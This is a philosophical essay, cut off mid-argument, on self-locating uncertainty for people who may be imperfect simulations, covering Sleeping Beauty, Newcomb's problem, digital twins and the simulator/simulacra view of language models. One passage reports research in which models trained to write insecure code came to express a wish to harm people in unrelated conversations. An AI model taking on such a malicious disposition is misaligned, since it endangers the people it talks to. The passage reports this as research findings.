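# Self-Locating Uncertainty in Simulated and Approximate Worlds

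## Self-location, simulation and approximate models

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when you are, and it can remain even if you know what the world is like. Philosophers have studied it mostly through stories about amnesia, duplication and sleeping drugs, but it also arises when somebody models a person. Suppose Mara reads that a firm has built a model of her from incomplete records: her emails, ten years of card payments and a few hours of video. The firm is running the model to predict how she will respond to a job offer. In each run, a simulated woman opens the offer, reads the same news and wonders what to do. Mara has just opened the offer and read the news. Should she think that she might be one of the simulated women? If so, how confident should she be that she is one, and should that affect how she responds to the offer?

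The simulation argument raises a similar question on a larger scale, inferring the odds of being simulated from how many simulated people there may be. In Mara's case, the firm's records also have gaps. They might contain nothing about her childhood, for example, so the model supplies a plausible one, perhaps a different one on each run, and none of the simulated women is exactly Mara. Each of them still remembers a childhood, so Mara can't rule out being simulated just because she remembers one too.

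### Models, copies and minds

A data-generating process is whatever produces the observations that a model is meant to reproduce. The weather over a town, for example, is the data-generating process behind the town's thermometer readings. A generative model is one that someone can run to produce new samples resembling the output of such a process. A weather simulator can produce a July that never happened but that a local would find believable. In Mara's case, the data-generating process is Mara herself, along with the jobs, friends and accidents that shaped what she wrote and bought. The firm's program is the generative model, and Mara is the original, the person it models.

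An exact copy has the same internal states, evidence and behaviour as the original. If you save a chess program in the middle of a game and open the file on a second, identical computer, you get an exact copy, which will make the same next move unless the program uses randomness. An imperfect model of the original produces a near-copy, an agent similar but not identical to the original. A chess program trained on one club player's games might open as she does and fall into the same traps, but play endgames very differently because few of her recorded games got that far.

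Two agents can also behave alike but have different evidence. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) distinguishes exact copies, which have all the same observations as the agent, from copies in a decision-theoretic sense, which act the same in all relevant situations. A simulated woman might accept the job in exactly the circumstances in which Mara would, but remember a different school. It is not obvious whether Mara should think she might be this woman.

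Asking whether you are a simulation presupposes that a simulation could have a point of view. Most authors who discuss this assume functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) calls simplistic, pain is whatever state tends to result from bodily injury and to cause distress, a desire to be rid of it, and wincing. In humans, some kind of neural activity may play that role. If a silicon state plays it in another creature, that creature can be in pain too. The roles include relations among internal states as well as outward behaviour, so functionalism does not imply that every program that can imitate Mara's emails has a mind.

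The assumption is popular but contested. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, though not all of them answered every question. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 33% accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, more than chose any rival view but well short of a majority. Asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54% leaned towards calling it death and 27% towards survival. Someone who thought the emulation would be conscious but a different person could also answer "death", so this second result bears less directly on Mara's question than it might seem to.

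### Uncertainty about the world and about one's place in it

Mara may not know how many times the firm has run its model. That is uncertainty about the world, and a complete enough history would remove it. But Mara could read a history that lists every run and describes every woman who ever opened the offer, and still not know which of those women she is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates the difference with a case from John Perry. An amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, is lost in the Stanford library, where he reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he may still not know that he is Lingens or that he is in that library. David Lewis gave a purer case, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain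 and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is.

Such ignorance affects how people act. In another of Perry's examples, a shopper follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the customer with the torn sack, until he realises that the sack is in his own cart. He believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but only the belief that he himself was making it got him to stop and rearrange the cart.

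Lewis represents these beliefs using centres. A centre is a particular person at a particular time in a particular possible world, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. Mara reading the offer at nine o'clock is one centre, and the woman reading it in the firm's third run is another in the same world. Credence is degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Lewis proposes that an agent spreads credence over centres instead of the whole worlds used in older theories, and the credences still sum to 1.

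Some uncertainty only sounds self-locating. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, points out that if you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, you are wondering which of several possible worlds is actual, because you wake at just one time that morning in each of them. Adlam calls this uncertainty superficially self-locating. Pure self-locating uncertainty is between centres in the same world. Suppose an experimenter replaces you with two identical copies and dyes the left-hand copy's hair blue and the right-hand copy's green. Before looking in a mirror, each copy can know every physical fact about the experiment and still not know which copy she is.

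Adlam then changes the case so that one of the dyes stings, and the copy with sore eyes does not know which. Her question is now whether the person with sore eyes has blue hair. This is an ordinary question about the world, and evidence about the dyes would bear on it. Near-copies often differ in what they experience or remember, so some of what looks like pure self-locating uncertainty in Mara's case may be ordinary uncertainty about the world. The distinction matters to Adlam, who holds that no assignment of credence in the pure cases is rationally compelling. Most of the literature assumes that there is a right assignment and tries to find it.

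### Sleeping Beauty, halving and thirding

The main test case for such assignments mixes the two sorts of uncertainty. In the version made famous by *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000), researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, a drug makes her forget it. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what credence should she have that the coin landed heads?

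Beauty knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so waking seems to give her no new information, and her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. But if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads, which suggests a credence of 1/3.

Elga defends 1/3 with a more careful derivation. On waking, Beauty could be at any of three centres: Monday after heads (H1), Monday after tails (T1) or Tuesday after tails (T2). Suppose first that she learns the coin landed tails. She is then at T1 or T2, which feel identical and belong to the same world. By the indifference principle, centres in the same world with the same evidence deserve equal credence, so P(T1) = P(T2).

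Suppose instead that she learns it is Monday. The researchers need the coin only to decide about Tuesday, so they could toss it after Monday's waking, and Elga argues that the timing should make no difference to her answer. Her credence in heads is then her credence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads, which is 1/2. So P(H1) = P(T1). All three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3.

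Oddly, Beauty's credence in heads moves from 1/2 to 1/3 without her learning anything that rules out a possible world. Elga's explanation is that the day has become relevant to whether the coin landed heads. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, so her overall credence is the weighted average, 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

Lewis took the other side. He argued that Beauty has no new relevant evidence, so P(H1) stays at 1/2, and the indifference principle divides the remaining half equally between T1 and T2, at 1/4 each. The problem arises when she learns that it is Monday. The usual rule for learning, conditionalization, is to drop the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescale the rest. Her credence in heads then becomes 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, even though the coin is fair and perhaps hasn't been tossed yet. Lewis accepted this result.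 "Double halfers" instead keep her credence at 1/2 both before and after the news, which means giving up conditionalization for news of this sort.

*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) gives a further argument against Lewis's version. It supposes that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she has no evidence about the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2, and part of that credence goes to the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. When the researchers then wake her, she can rule out that possibility, because after heads she sleeps through Tuesday. She can't rule out either day if the coin landed tails, so her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If she gave 1/4 to each combination of day and coin in the dream, it falls to 1/3.

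A follower of Lewis could reply that the original Beauty does not dream, or that the norms of rationality do not apply to dreamers. Ackermans answers that philosophers commonly apply those norms to things that are never awake, such as teams of scientists. The argument seems strong against Lewis, but it relies on conditionalization, so it is weaker against double halfers.

Ackermans reports that most published positions are thirder. The wider profession is less settled. Of the 429 philosophers who answered the question for PhilPapers, 28% favoured one-third, 19% favoured one-half, and more than half gave some other response. According to Schwarz, halving is more plausible if rational belief has to obey norms that genuinely link one time to another, and thirding follows otherwise.

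Thirding and halving both generalise beyond coin cases. Suppose that world w has prior probability P(w) and contains N(w) centres that match the agent's evidence, with at least one in every world. Thirding gives each matching centre credence in proportion to the expected number of agents in that position. World w therefore gets credence P(w)N(w) divided by the sum of that product over all worlds, so worlds with more matching agents gain credence relative to those with fewer. Halving keeps each world's credence at P(w) and divides it equally among the world's matching centres, giving each P(w)/N(w).

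The choice between thirding and halving can matter a lot to Mara. Suppose she thinks the firm is equally likely to have run its model once or nine times, and she treats every simulated woman as a perfect match for herself. There are then two matching centres in one world and ten in the other. Thirding gives each of the twelve a credence of 1/12, and since the original Mara appears once in each world, her credence that she is the original is 1/6. Halving gives 1/4 + 1/20, or 3/10. Both figures depend on the match being perfect, which the gaps in the firm's records make doubtful.

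### Newcomb's problem

Mara also has to decide about the job, and her decision may be evidence about what the simulated women decide. Decision theorists have long disputed whether such evidence should count as a reason for acting. The dispute goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. She knows all of this.

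| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It weighs each outcome by its probability given the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way people choose, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing has 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. With these payoffs, it does so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

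Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The prediction has already been made, and the agent can't change it. If her credence that the million is in the box is q, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. So CDT recommends two-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains the underlying idea that a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one.

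The usual objection to CDT is that one-boxers end up richer. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can accept that it would be rational to become a one-boxer before the prediction, if you could, and still hold that two-boxing is rational once the boxes are in front of you. The ex ante optimal policy is the one the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand, which Cooper and colleagues take to be one-boxing here. In the PhilPapers survey, 39% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 31% favoured one-boxing.

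The same conflict arises without a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If the players are psychological twins who cannot communicate, each twin's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates too, but it has no effect on what the other does. CDT recommends refusing, while EDT recommends cooperating if the twins are similar enough. Mara and her near-copies resemble such twins in some ways, although nobody has told her how similar the copies are to her.

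CDT's case for two-boxing also assumes that the agent is choosing after the prediction. If the predictor works by simulating her, she cannot be sure of this, because she may be the simulation whose choice determines whether the million goes into the box.

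## What an imperfect model of a person produces

A predictor who simulates you has to work from incomplete records. Suppose a historian wants to know what Ada, a schoolteacher in a nineteenth-century port town, did one March morning when her brother wrote to ask for a loan. Her reply has not survived, but the historian has 300 of her other letters, all written after she turned thirty, and he fits a model to them. Each run of the model produces a woman who wakes up, reads the brother's letter and decides whether to lend him the money. The historian runs it 1,000 times. Assume, with the functionalists, that each run is detailed enough for the woman in it to have a point of view.

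The letters are compatible with many different Adas. Suppose they don't settle where she grew up, and the historian gives probability 0.6 to the port, 0.3 to a farm inland and 0.1 to somewhere abroad. If he put every sampled Ada in the port, he would ignore two possibilities he takes seriously. So for each run, the program draws a childhood according to these probabilities, then a morning that fits both the childhood and the letters. About 600 of the women remember the port, 300 the farm and 100 another country, although the real Ada had only one childhood.

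In symbols, the probability that a run produces a particular Ada is an average over the hypotheses that the records leave open:

p(a | r) = Σₕ p(a | h, r) × p(h | r)

Here r stands for the records, a for one sampled Ada with her memories and her decision, and h for one way of filling in what the letters omit. p(h | r) is the probability of that hypothesis given the letters. By Bayes' theorem, it is proportional to the hypothesis's prior probability times the probability of the letters if the hypothesis is true. p(a | h, r) is the probability of getting exactly this Ada if the hypothesis is true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses, and statisticians call the result the posterior predictive distribution.

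The same averaging gives the probability of any single fact about her. Suppose an Ada from the port would lend the money with probability 0.8, one from the farm with probability 0.5 and one from abroad with probability 0.2. The probability that a sampled Ada lends is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65, so about 650 of the 1,000 lend. If the historian had used only his most probable hypothesis, the port, about 800 would have lent, and he would have been too confident that she would lend.

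### Four sources of difference

Engineers and statisticians have studied for decades why simulators' results differ from the real systems they model. The *BACCO tutorial*, a guide to the statistics of simulators, gives two reasons: modellers don't know the right values for a model's inputs, and they can't be sure that the model represents the real system correctly. The simulation of Ada also differs from the real Ada because the historian leaves out detail to save computation and because each run involves randomness.

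Missing information, such as the details of Ada's childhood, makes the sampled Adas differ from one another, and better records would reduce the differences. If somebody found a box of Ada's schoolbooks in the port, the probability of the port hypothesis would rise towards 1, and few of the next 1,000 runs would produce an Ada who remembers a farm.

A wrong assumption in the model can instead shift all 1,000 women in the same direction. Suppose the historian assumes that Ada's letters to her family show how she felt, when she actually hid her worries from them. Every sampled Ada is then too cheerful. Another 1,000 runs would repeat the error, and more letters to the family would only make the historian more confident that she was cheerful.

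Fitting can make this worse. The statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan write an observation as the sum of the model's output, a discrepancy term for what the model gets wrong, and measurement noise. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that if modellers omit the discrepancy term, fitting forces a model with the wrong structure to match the data, often distorting its parameters. The historian's model might make Ada unusually indifferent to money because it can't otherwise reconcile her cheerful letters with her large debts. The sampled Adas would then lend too readily. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends a discrepancy term when a model's predictions get worse under new conditions. The historian could check for this by fitting the model without Ada's letters to a friend, then testing how well it predicts them.

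Even a historian who knew how to model Ada correctly might not have the computing power to do it. He might update her mood once a minute instead of continuously, or give her neighbours a few stock remarks each. He knows about these shortcuts, so he can estimate their effect by running a few finer-grained simulations and comparing the results. But it is often hard to tell from the results whether an error comes from a shortcut or a wrong assumption. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025), engineers commonly count numerical error as part of model error because they usually can't separate the two.

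Finally, two runs can start with the same childhood and the same opinion of the brother and still end differently, because the program randomly chooses among possible thoughts and actions. Computers usually generate such choices from a starting number called the seed. If the historian restarts the program with the same seed and settings, it produces an exact copy of the previous simulated woman, though still not an exact copy of Ada. Some of this randomness may belong in the model. If Ada could have either made or refused the loan, a program in which she always lent would be a worse model of her.

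The historian can calculate how much of the variation comes from each source. In the example, the variance in whether the women lend is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Of this, 0.0405, or 18%, comes from differences between the three childhoods, and the remaining 82% is variation among women with the same childhood. So even if he learned where Ada grew up, his 1,000 Adas would probably still disagree about the loan.

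### How small errors add up

A model that is very accurate at each step can still diverge from the original over a long run. Suppose that a run starts in exactly Ada's state, and that each step has a 0.001 probability of breaking the match between them. (If Ada's behaviour is partly random, you pair the model's random choices with hers so that they agree as often as possible.) The probability that the run matches her for n steps in a row is 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 steps that is 0.368, so the chance that the run departs from her at some point is about 63%.

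The chance that a run has departed from the original at least once passes one half at step 693. After 5,000 steps, only about seven in 1,000 such runs would never have departed. If each step covers one second of Ada's morning, 1,000 steps cover less than seventeen minutes, and she may still be reading her brother's letter.

This calculation counts departures but doesn't measure how much each one matters, which depends on what happens next. In most simulators, each predicted state becomes an input to the next prediction, so a small early error can produce larger errors later. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a review of models that predict how an environment will change, reports several ways of limiting this growth in error but none that eliminates it. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the same field, warns that an error of only 1% per step can lead to dramatic divergence.

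Errors don't always grow, though. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compares several such models over increasingly long predictions. MoSim was accurate at first, but its error grew exponentially. Three others degraded less. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

People's lives probably contain both sorts of process. If a sampled Ada writes a different word for "sorry", her day may well match the original's again by lunchtime, because school starts at nine whatever she writes. If she lends money she can't spare, her next ten years may differ from the original's. There is some evidence that predictions of behaviour get worse with length. *TwinVoice* (2025) describes a test called BehaviorChain, in which language models repeatedly predicted a character's next action from a profile and a history. They did worse as the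 chains got longer.

### Models of real people

The formula describes what a good model would do with the records, but actual models of individuals often make surprisingly little use of them. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that simulate particular people. They gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes.

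They scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the answer scale. Correlation measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people, such as who is keener to share a news story. For comparison, they also scored random answers and versions of the model given less personal information.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
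|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers get an accuracy of 0.629, so the twins' 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds. Using the full set of answers did not significantly improve accuracy over using demographics alone. It did improve the correlation, but only to about 0.2, and the twins varied less than the people did. If the historian's model behaved like these twins, he might get 1,000 versions of a typical Victorian schoolteacher with a few of Ada's opinions.

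Others have reported better results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites twins built from interviews that reached a normalized accuracy of 0.83 on a standard American social survey, or 0.86 with survey answers added, against 0.74 for twins built from demographics only. Normalized accuracy compares a twin's success with how consistently people repeat their own answers. Peng and colleagues object that the data behind the interview twins are not public and that the test questions may overlap with what came up in the interviews. A model can also score well without resembling the person, by giving the answers that most people give. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that many models that predict personality scores with low average error stay close to what one would guess about anybody. GPT-4, now an old model, was the best exception, but only for some traits.

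Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested an imitation through conversation in *Who are you?*. They built a system from ten years of one author's messages, then asked the author's friends and colleagues to chat with two anonymous partners for up to ten minutes and pick out the author. When the system competed with a friend who was impersonating the author, the judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author, they picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so they show little about how good the imitation was. In a separate test the paper describes, imitations did much better with strangers than with acquaintances, which suggests that how close a near-copy seems may depend a lot on who is judging it.

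### Simulators and simulacra

"The model of Ada" could mean the historian's program or one of the women it produces. In 2022 a writer known as janus drew this distinction for language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text. If you feed each prediction back in as part of the text, such a program can produce a scene with people in it. Janus used "simulator" for the rule that runs and "simulacra" for the entities that appear when it runs.

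In Conway's Game of Life, a fixed rule switches the cells of a grid on and off. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid and others stay in place, but the rule itself doesn't move. Similarly, a sampled Ada can be bad at arithmetic without the historian's program being bad at it, because the program may be accurately representing a woman who was. The program doesn't share her aims either, since it would just as readily produce a brother who wants the opposite.

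One simulacrum can also appear in many runs. On this view, "the simulated Ada" is a pattern that you can see properly only across many runs. She lends in about 650 runs out of 1,000 and apologises for her handwriting in nearly all. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly defines a persona as the hidden characteristics that persist across documents from one speaker. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona, because the way she responds to each situation persists. However, the pattern is too broad to be a centre, because a woman wondering where she is must be wondering about her place in a particular run.

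Some readers thought "speculator" was more accurate than "simulator". A simulation sounds like a faithful reproduction, but a language model learns from scattered samples of what people wrote and can only guess at the people. "Speculator" seems right for the historian's program, which would give Ada a childhood however little evidence it had. But "speculation" would be an odd word for a woman with a point of view, even if her childhood is a guess.

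Janus was writing about base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers now put most models through post-training, which focuses on the replies of one character, a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the simulator picture still largely applies after post-training. In this account, a model learns many characters from its training text, and post-training selects and refines one of them.

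Their evidence includes the finding that models trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This makes sense if the training makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would write such code. The effect disappeared when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, which fits this explanation because a character who writes it on request need not be malicious. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the characters account for everything these systems do. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also argues that recent work on personas favours treating them as fairly stable, with lasting beliefs and values, rather than as fleeting, as in the original picture.

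Other evidence counts against a pure simulator picture. There is no reason to expect a pure simulator to treat its own writing differently from anyone else's. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave each of five post-trained models answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by that model and some by the other four. Every model's predictions of what would come next were more confident on its own answers. A base model showed no such gap. G. and Lindsey interpret this as a shift from simulating a character towards acting as one.

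The result would be hard to explain if the program related to all its characters in the same way. But part of the explanation may be that a model assigns high probability to its own text, and its predictions become more certain after high-probability text. Base models show a weaker form of this effect, so the gap need not involve any special connection between the model and the assistant.

Post-training may make a set of near-copies less varied. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reviews studies in which post-trained models gave similar answers whatever identity the researchers assigned them, and others in which base models came closer to the spread of human survey answers. The historian might therefore get a better range of Adas from a base model.

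### Acting on evidence that nobody has

A model can predict a person as well as the records allow and still produce someone who acts strangely. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) analyses two ways this happens, both of which arise when a program trained to predict other people's actions starts to generate actions of its own.

The first is auto-suggestive delusion, which Ortega and colleagues had described in 2021. For example, an expert trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall always makes a profit by buying before rises and selling before falls. A model trained on records of her trades, without her private information, correctly learns that profit follows whatever she does. When the model generates its own trades, it buys or sells at random but still predicts a profit each time. It treats its own buying as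 evidence that the price will rise, which was true only of the expert's buying.

Something similar could happen to Ada. Suppose the real Ada knew how much her brother owed, lent him money only when the debt was small, and never mentioned the amount in a letter. In one run, the program happens to pick "lend" and then treats the loan as evidence that the debt was small. The sampled Ada spends the rest of the morning unworried, as though she had seen her brother's accounts, when she has no evidence of how much he owes.

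Douglas and colleagues add a second failure, predictor-policy incoherence, in which a simulated agent acts as if someone less competent will make its later choices. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

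A model trained on players who choose cards at random may avoid the best opening when asked to play like a winner, because most of those players fail to follow it up correctly. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, since they have to pick two more diamonds by luck. Those who start with a heart win half the time. Winners are therefore twice as likely to have started with a heart as with a diamond, so the simulated player starts with a diamond only a third of the time. Yet it would finish correctly every time it did, because all the winners who started with a diamond finished correctly.

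Training the model on its own actions and their real results helps with both problems. More data of the original kind would cure neither, because the predictions about the original players are already correct. In the trading case, the new records include purchases followed by losses, so buying no longer predicts a profit. In the card game, the simulated player wins every game that it opens with a diamond and half of those that it opens with a heart. If you retrain the model on the games that this player wins, each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond opening. The probability of that opening rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal strategy for games of a fixed length with finitely many states and actions, provided that every action had a nonzero probability at the start.

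They also tried retraining on small models. One was trained to open a 15-switch padlock using examples from experts who knew the code. The last five digits changed from game to game, and the model never saw them. After retraining on its own attempts, it mostly stopped predicting success where there was none, and a measure of its delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%. Another model learned tic-tac-toe from a list of all possible games. When told to win and given the first move against a random opponent, it scored 0.71 on average, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5. After two rounds of retraining, it scored 0.83. Its incoherence fell and then rose again, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem guarantees coherence only in the long run. These are toy cases, and Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models for later work.

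Retraining may not help the historian much anyway. He could check an attempt on the padlock by seeing whether it opens, but nobody can tell him whether a sampled Ada was right about her brother's debts. If he retrained the program on its own output without that feedback, it would learn more about sampled Adas but nothing more about the real Ada. If he kept only the runs that turned out well, he would end up with an Ada who handled her brother better than the real one did.

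## Which near-copies you could be

All of the historian's 1,000 simulated Adas differ from the real one, some only slightly. Suppose, contrary to history, that Ada knows about the project, and that the program gives every simulated Ada the same knowledge. A woman has just opened her brother's letter and wonders whether she is one of the 1,000. If she remembers the port, she can rule out being one of the 400 or so who remember a farm or a foreign country. But can she rule out being one whose memories differ from hers only in the colour of a dog?

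### Three tests of candidacy

Another agent might be someone you could be only if she has exactly your evidence, meaning everything you remember and perceive. Or it might be enough that you couldn't tell her evidence from yours, or that she behaves as you do. A conscious exact copy meets all three criteria.

Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines such a copy. Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, gets a message from people who never lie. They have put a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, where he is reading the same message, and they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should take seriously the possibility that he is the duplicate, since the duplicate also remembers growing up as Dr. Evil.

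Elga's argument applies to people in the same world whose situations are subjectively indistinguishable, for example because they have the same apparent memories and their experiences feel the same. Whether you focus on the memories being the same or on nobody being able to tell the people apart matters only for near-copies, because they can have different memories and still not know which of them they are. Suppose the real Ada remembers a brown dog and the woman in run 412 remembers a black one. They have different evidence, but neither can use the difference to work out who she is, because neither knows what colour the other remembers.

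The difference becomes useful if someone tells them about it. Elga retells Hartry Field's story about a maintenance man who is dusting brains in vats when he notices that their experiences come from a program labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". He reasonably starts to worry that he is one of them. If the label had been "maintenance man with toothache", and his teeth felt fine, he could stop worrying about those brains. Similarly, if Ada learns that the woman in run 412 remembers a black dog, she can be sure that she isn't that woman. Until then, part of her uncertainty is about the world, because she doesn't know which dog that woman remembers. The same is true in the case of Adlam's copy with sore eyes.

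Ada can't rely on her memories to learn what the real Ada remembers, either. Elga assumes that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch, so Dr. Evil can trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life and doubt only that the life was his. But the historian's program makes up childhoods, so if Ada is simulated, the brown dog she remembers may never have existed.

Requiring exactly the same evidence therefore seems too strict if it lets Ada rule out being a woman whose memories she doesn't know. But if indistinguishable evidence is enough, a series of small differences can lead to a contradiction. Ada may be unable to tell the brown of the dog she remembers from the slightly darker brown another woman remembers, and the same may be true of each woman and the next in a series that ends with a black dog. Each woman could then be the next one, although Ada couldn't be the last.

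Philosophers also dispute what counts as evidence. Some think your evidence depends on your surroundings as well as your experiences, so that a woman who sees a real letter has evidence that a woman with a matching experience of a simulated letter lacks. If so, even a perfect simulation would not have exactly Ada's evidence. Weatherson (2005) argues in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that Elga's concept of evidence creates difficulties for the indifference principle.

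Behaviour is a worse test of who you could be than either kind of evidence. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers the view that a detailed simulation of you would be a "zombie", which behaves as you do but isn't conscious. If you know you are conscious, you know you aren't the zombie, however well it predicts you. A candidate also doesn't have to behave as you do. Neal thinks a simulated person could be conscious and very similar to you but still choose differently, because some people's choices depend on small details of memory or timing. Two Adas might have the same evidence when they open the letter, even if one then lends the money and the other refuses. Before they decided, neither could tell which of the two she was. How similarly they behave may matter a lot to what Ada should do, but it doesn't determine which of them she could be.

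### Conditioning on everything you remember

Another approach avoids choosing among these tests. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes that you condition on everything you remember and perceive, down to your opinion of rice pudding. The conditioning is "full" because it includes all of this evidence, and "non-indexical" because you condition only on the fact that somebody has these memories and perceptions, leaving out the fact that they are yours.

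In Neal's example, you are one of N subjects in an experiment, and N is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. You toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability that N is 20 rises from 0.05 to 0.069. Neal thinks this is wrong because being in the experiment at all should change the probability by more than this, and which sequence you got should make no difference.

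Including the rest of your memories fixes the problem. Let ε be the tiny probability that any given subject has all of them. The probability that at least one of n subjects has them and also gets heads, tails, tails is almost exactly n × ε/8. The factor ε/8 is the same for every n, so it cancels, and the probability that N = n is n/210. That is 0.005 for one subject and 0.095 for twenty.

The same reasoning applies to Sleeping Beauty. As Neal points out, her two wakings after tails won't be exactly alike. A fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Let p be the probability that a given waking contains exactly the experiences that Beauty is having now, and suppose that the two days are independent. If the coin landed heads, the probability that she has these experiences at some point is p. If it landed tails, she has two chances, and the probability is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p −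 p². So her credence in heads should be

p / (p + 2p − p²) = 1 / (3 − p)

In any realistic case p is tiny, and the answer is 1/3. But if the experiences were certain to be the same at every waking, p would be 1 and the answer would be 1/2. It seems odd that a fly unconnected to the coin should matter so much. Neal replies that two perfectly identical wakings are arguably impossible even in principle, and that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about them much.

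He also describes a case in which the people involved obviously differ. A sailor has a girlfriend in each of two ports, and tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child (heads) or two, one with each woman (tails). After heads, the mother will be the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook that he hasn't read. You are his child and you haven't read the guidebook either. Your mother had a 1/2 chance of having a child after heads and was certain to have one after tails, so your credence that you are an only child should be 1/3, even though a half-sibling would have a different mother, city and life.

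If no two of the women match exactly, at most one woman in any complete history of Ada's world has all of Ada's memories. Once Ada knows the history, she knows who she is. She gives zero credence to being a woman who she knows remembers a black dog, because her own memories differ. But the runs that produced other women still matter, because each could have produced a woman with exactly Ada's memories.

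Suppose she remembers the farm and accepts the historian's probabilities. About 300 of the 1,000 simulated women remember a farm, and the probability that the real Ada would remember one was 0.3. The odds that she is simulated are therefore 300 to 0.3, or 1,000 to 1, the same as if she ignored the farm. Her other memories don't change the odds either, as long as the model produces them as often as it should. If it wrongly produced farms in only 3 runs out of 1,000, the odds would fall to 3 to 0.3, or 10 to 1. On this approach, the odds depend on how often the program would produce someone exactly like her, not on how closely the nearest simulated woman resembles her.

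### The continuity argument

Now suppose that there is only one simulated woman, and Ada knows exactly what she remembers. If the woman matches her perfectly, Ada might give a credence of 1/2 to being her. If the woman's dog is a shade darker than Ada's, both full non-indexical conditioning and the test of exact evidence reduce that to zero. This seems a large drop for such a small change. One can set out the worry as an argument:

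1. If the only simulated woman has exactly Ada's evidence, Ada's credence that she is that woman should be 1/2.
2. A trivial change, such as a slightly darker dog, would turn that woman into a near-copy.
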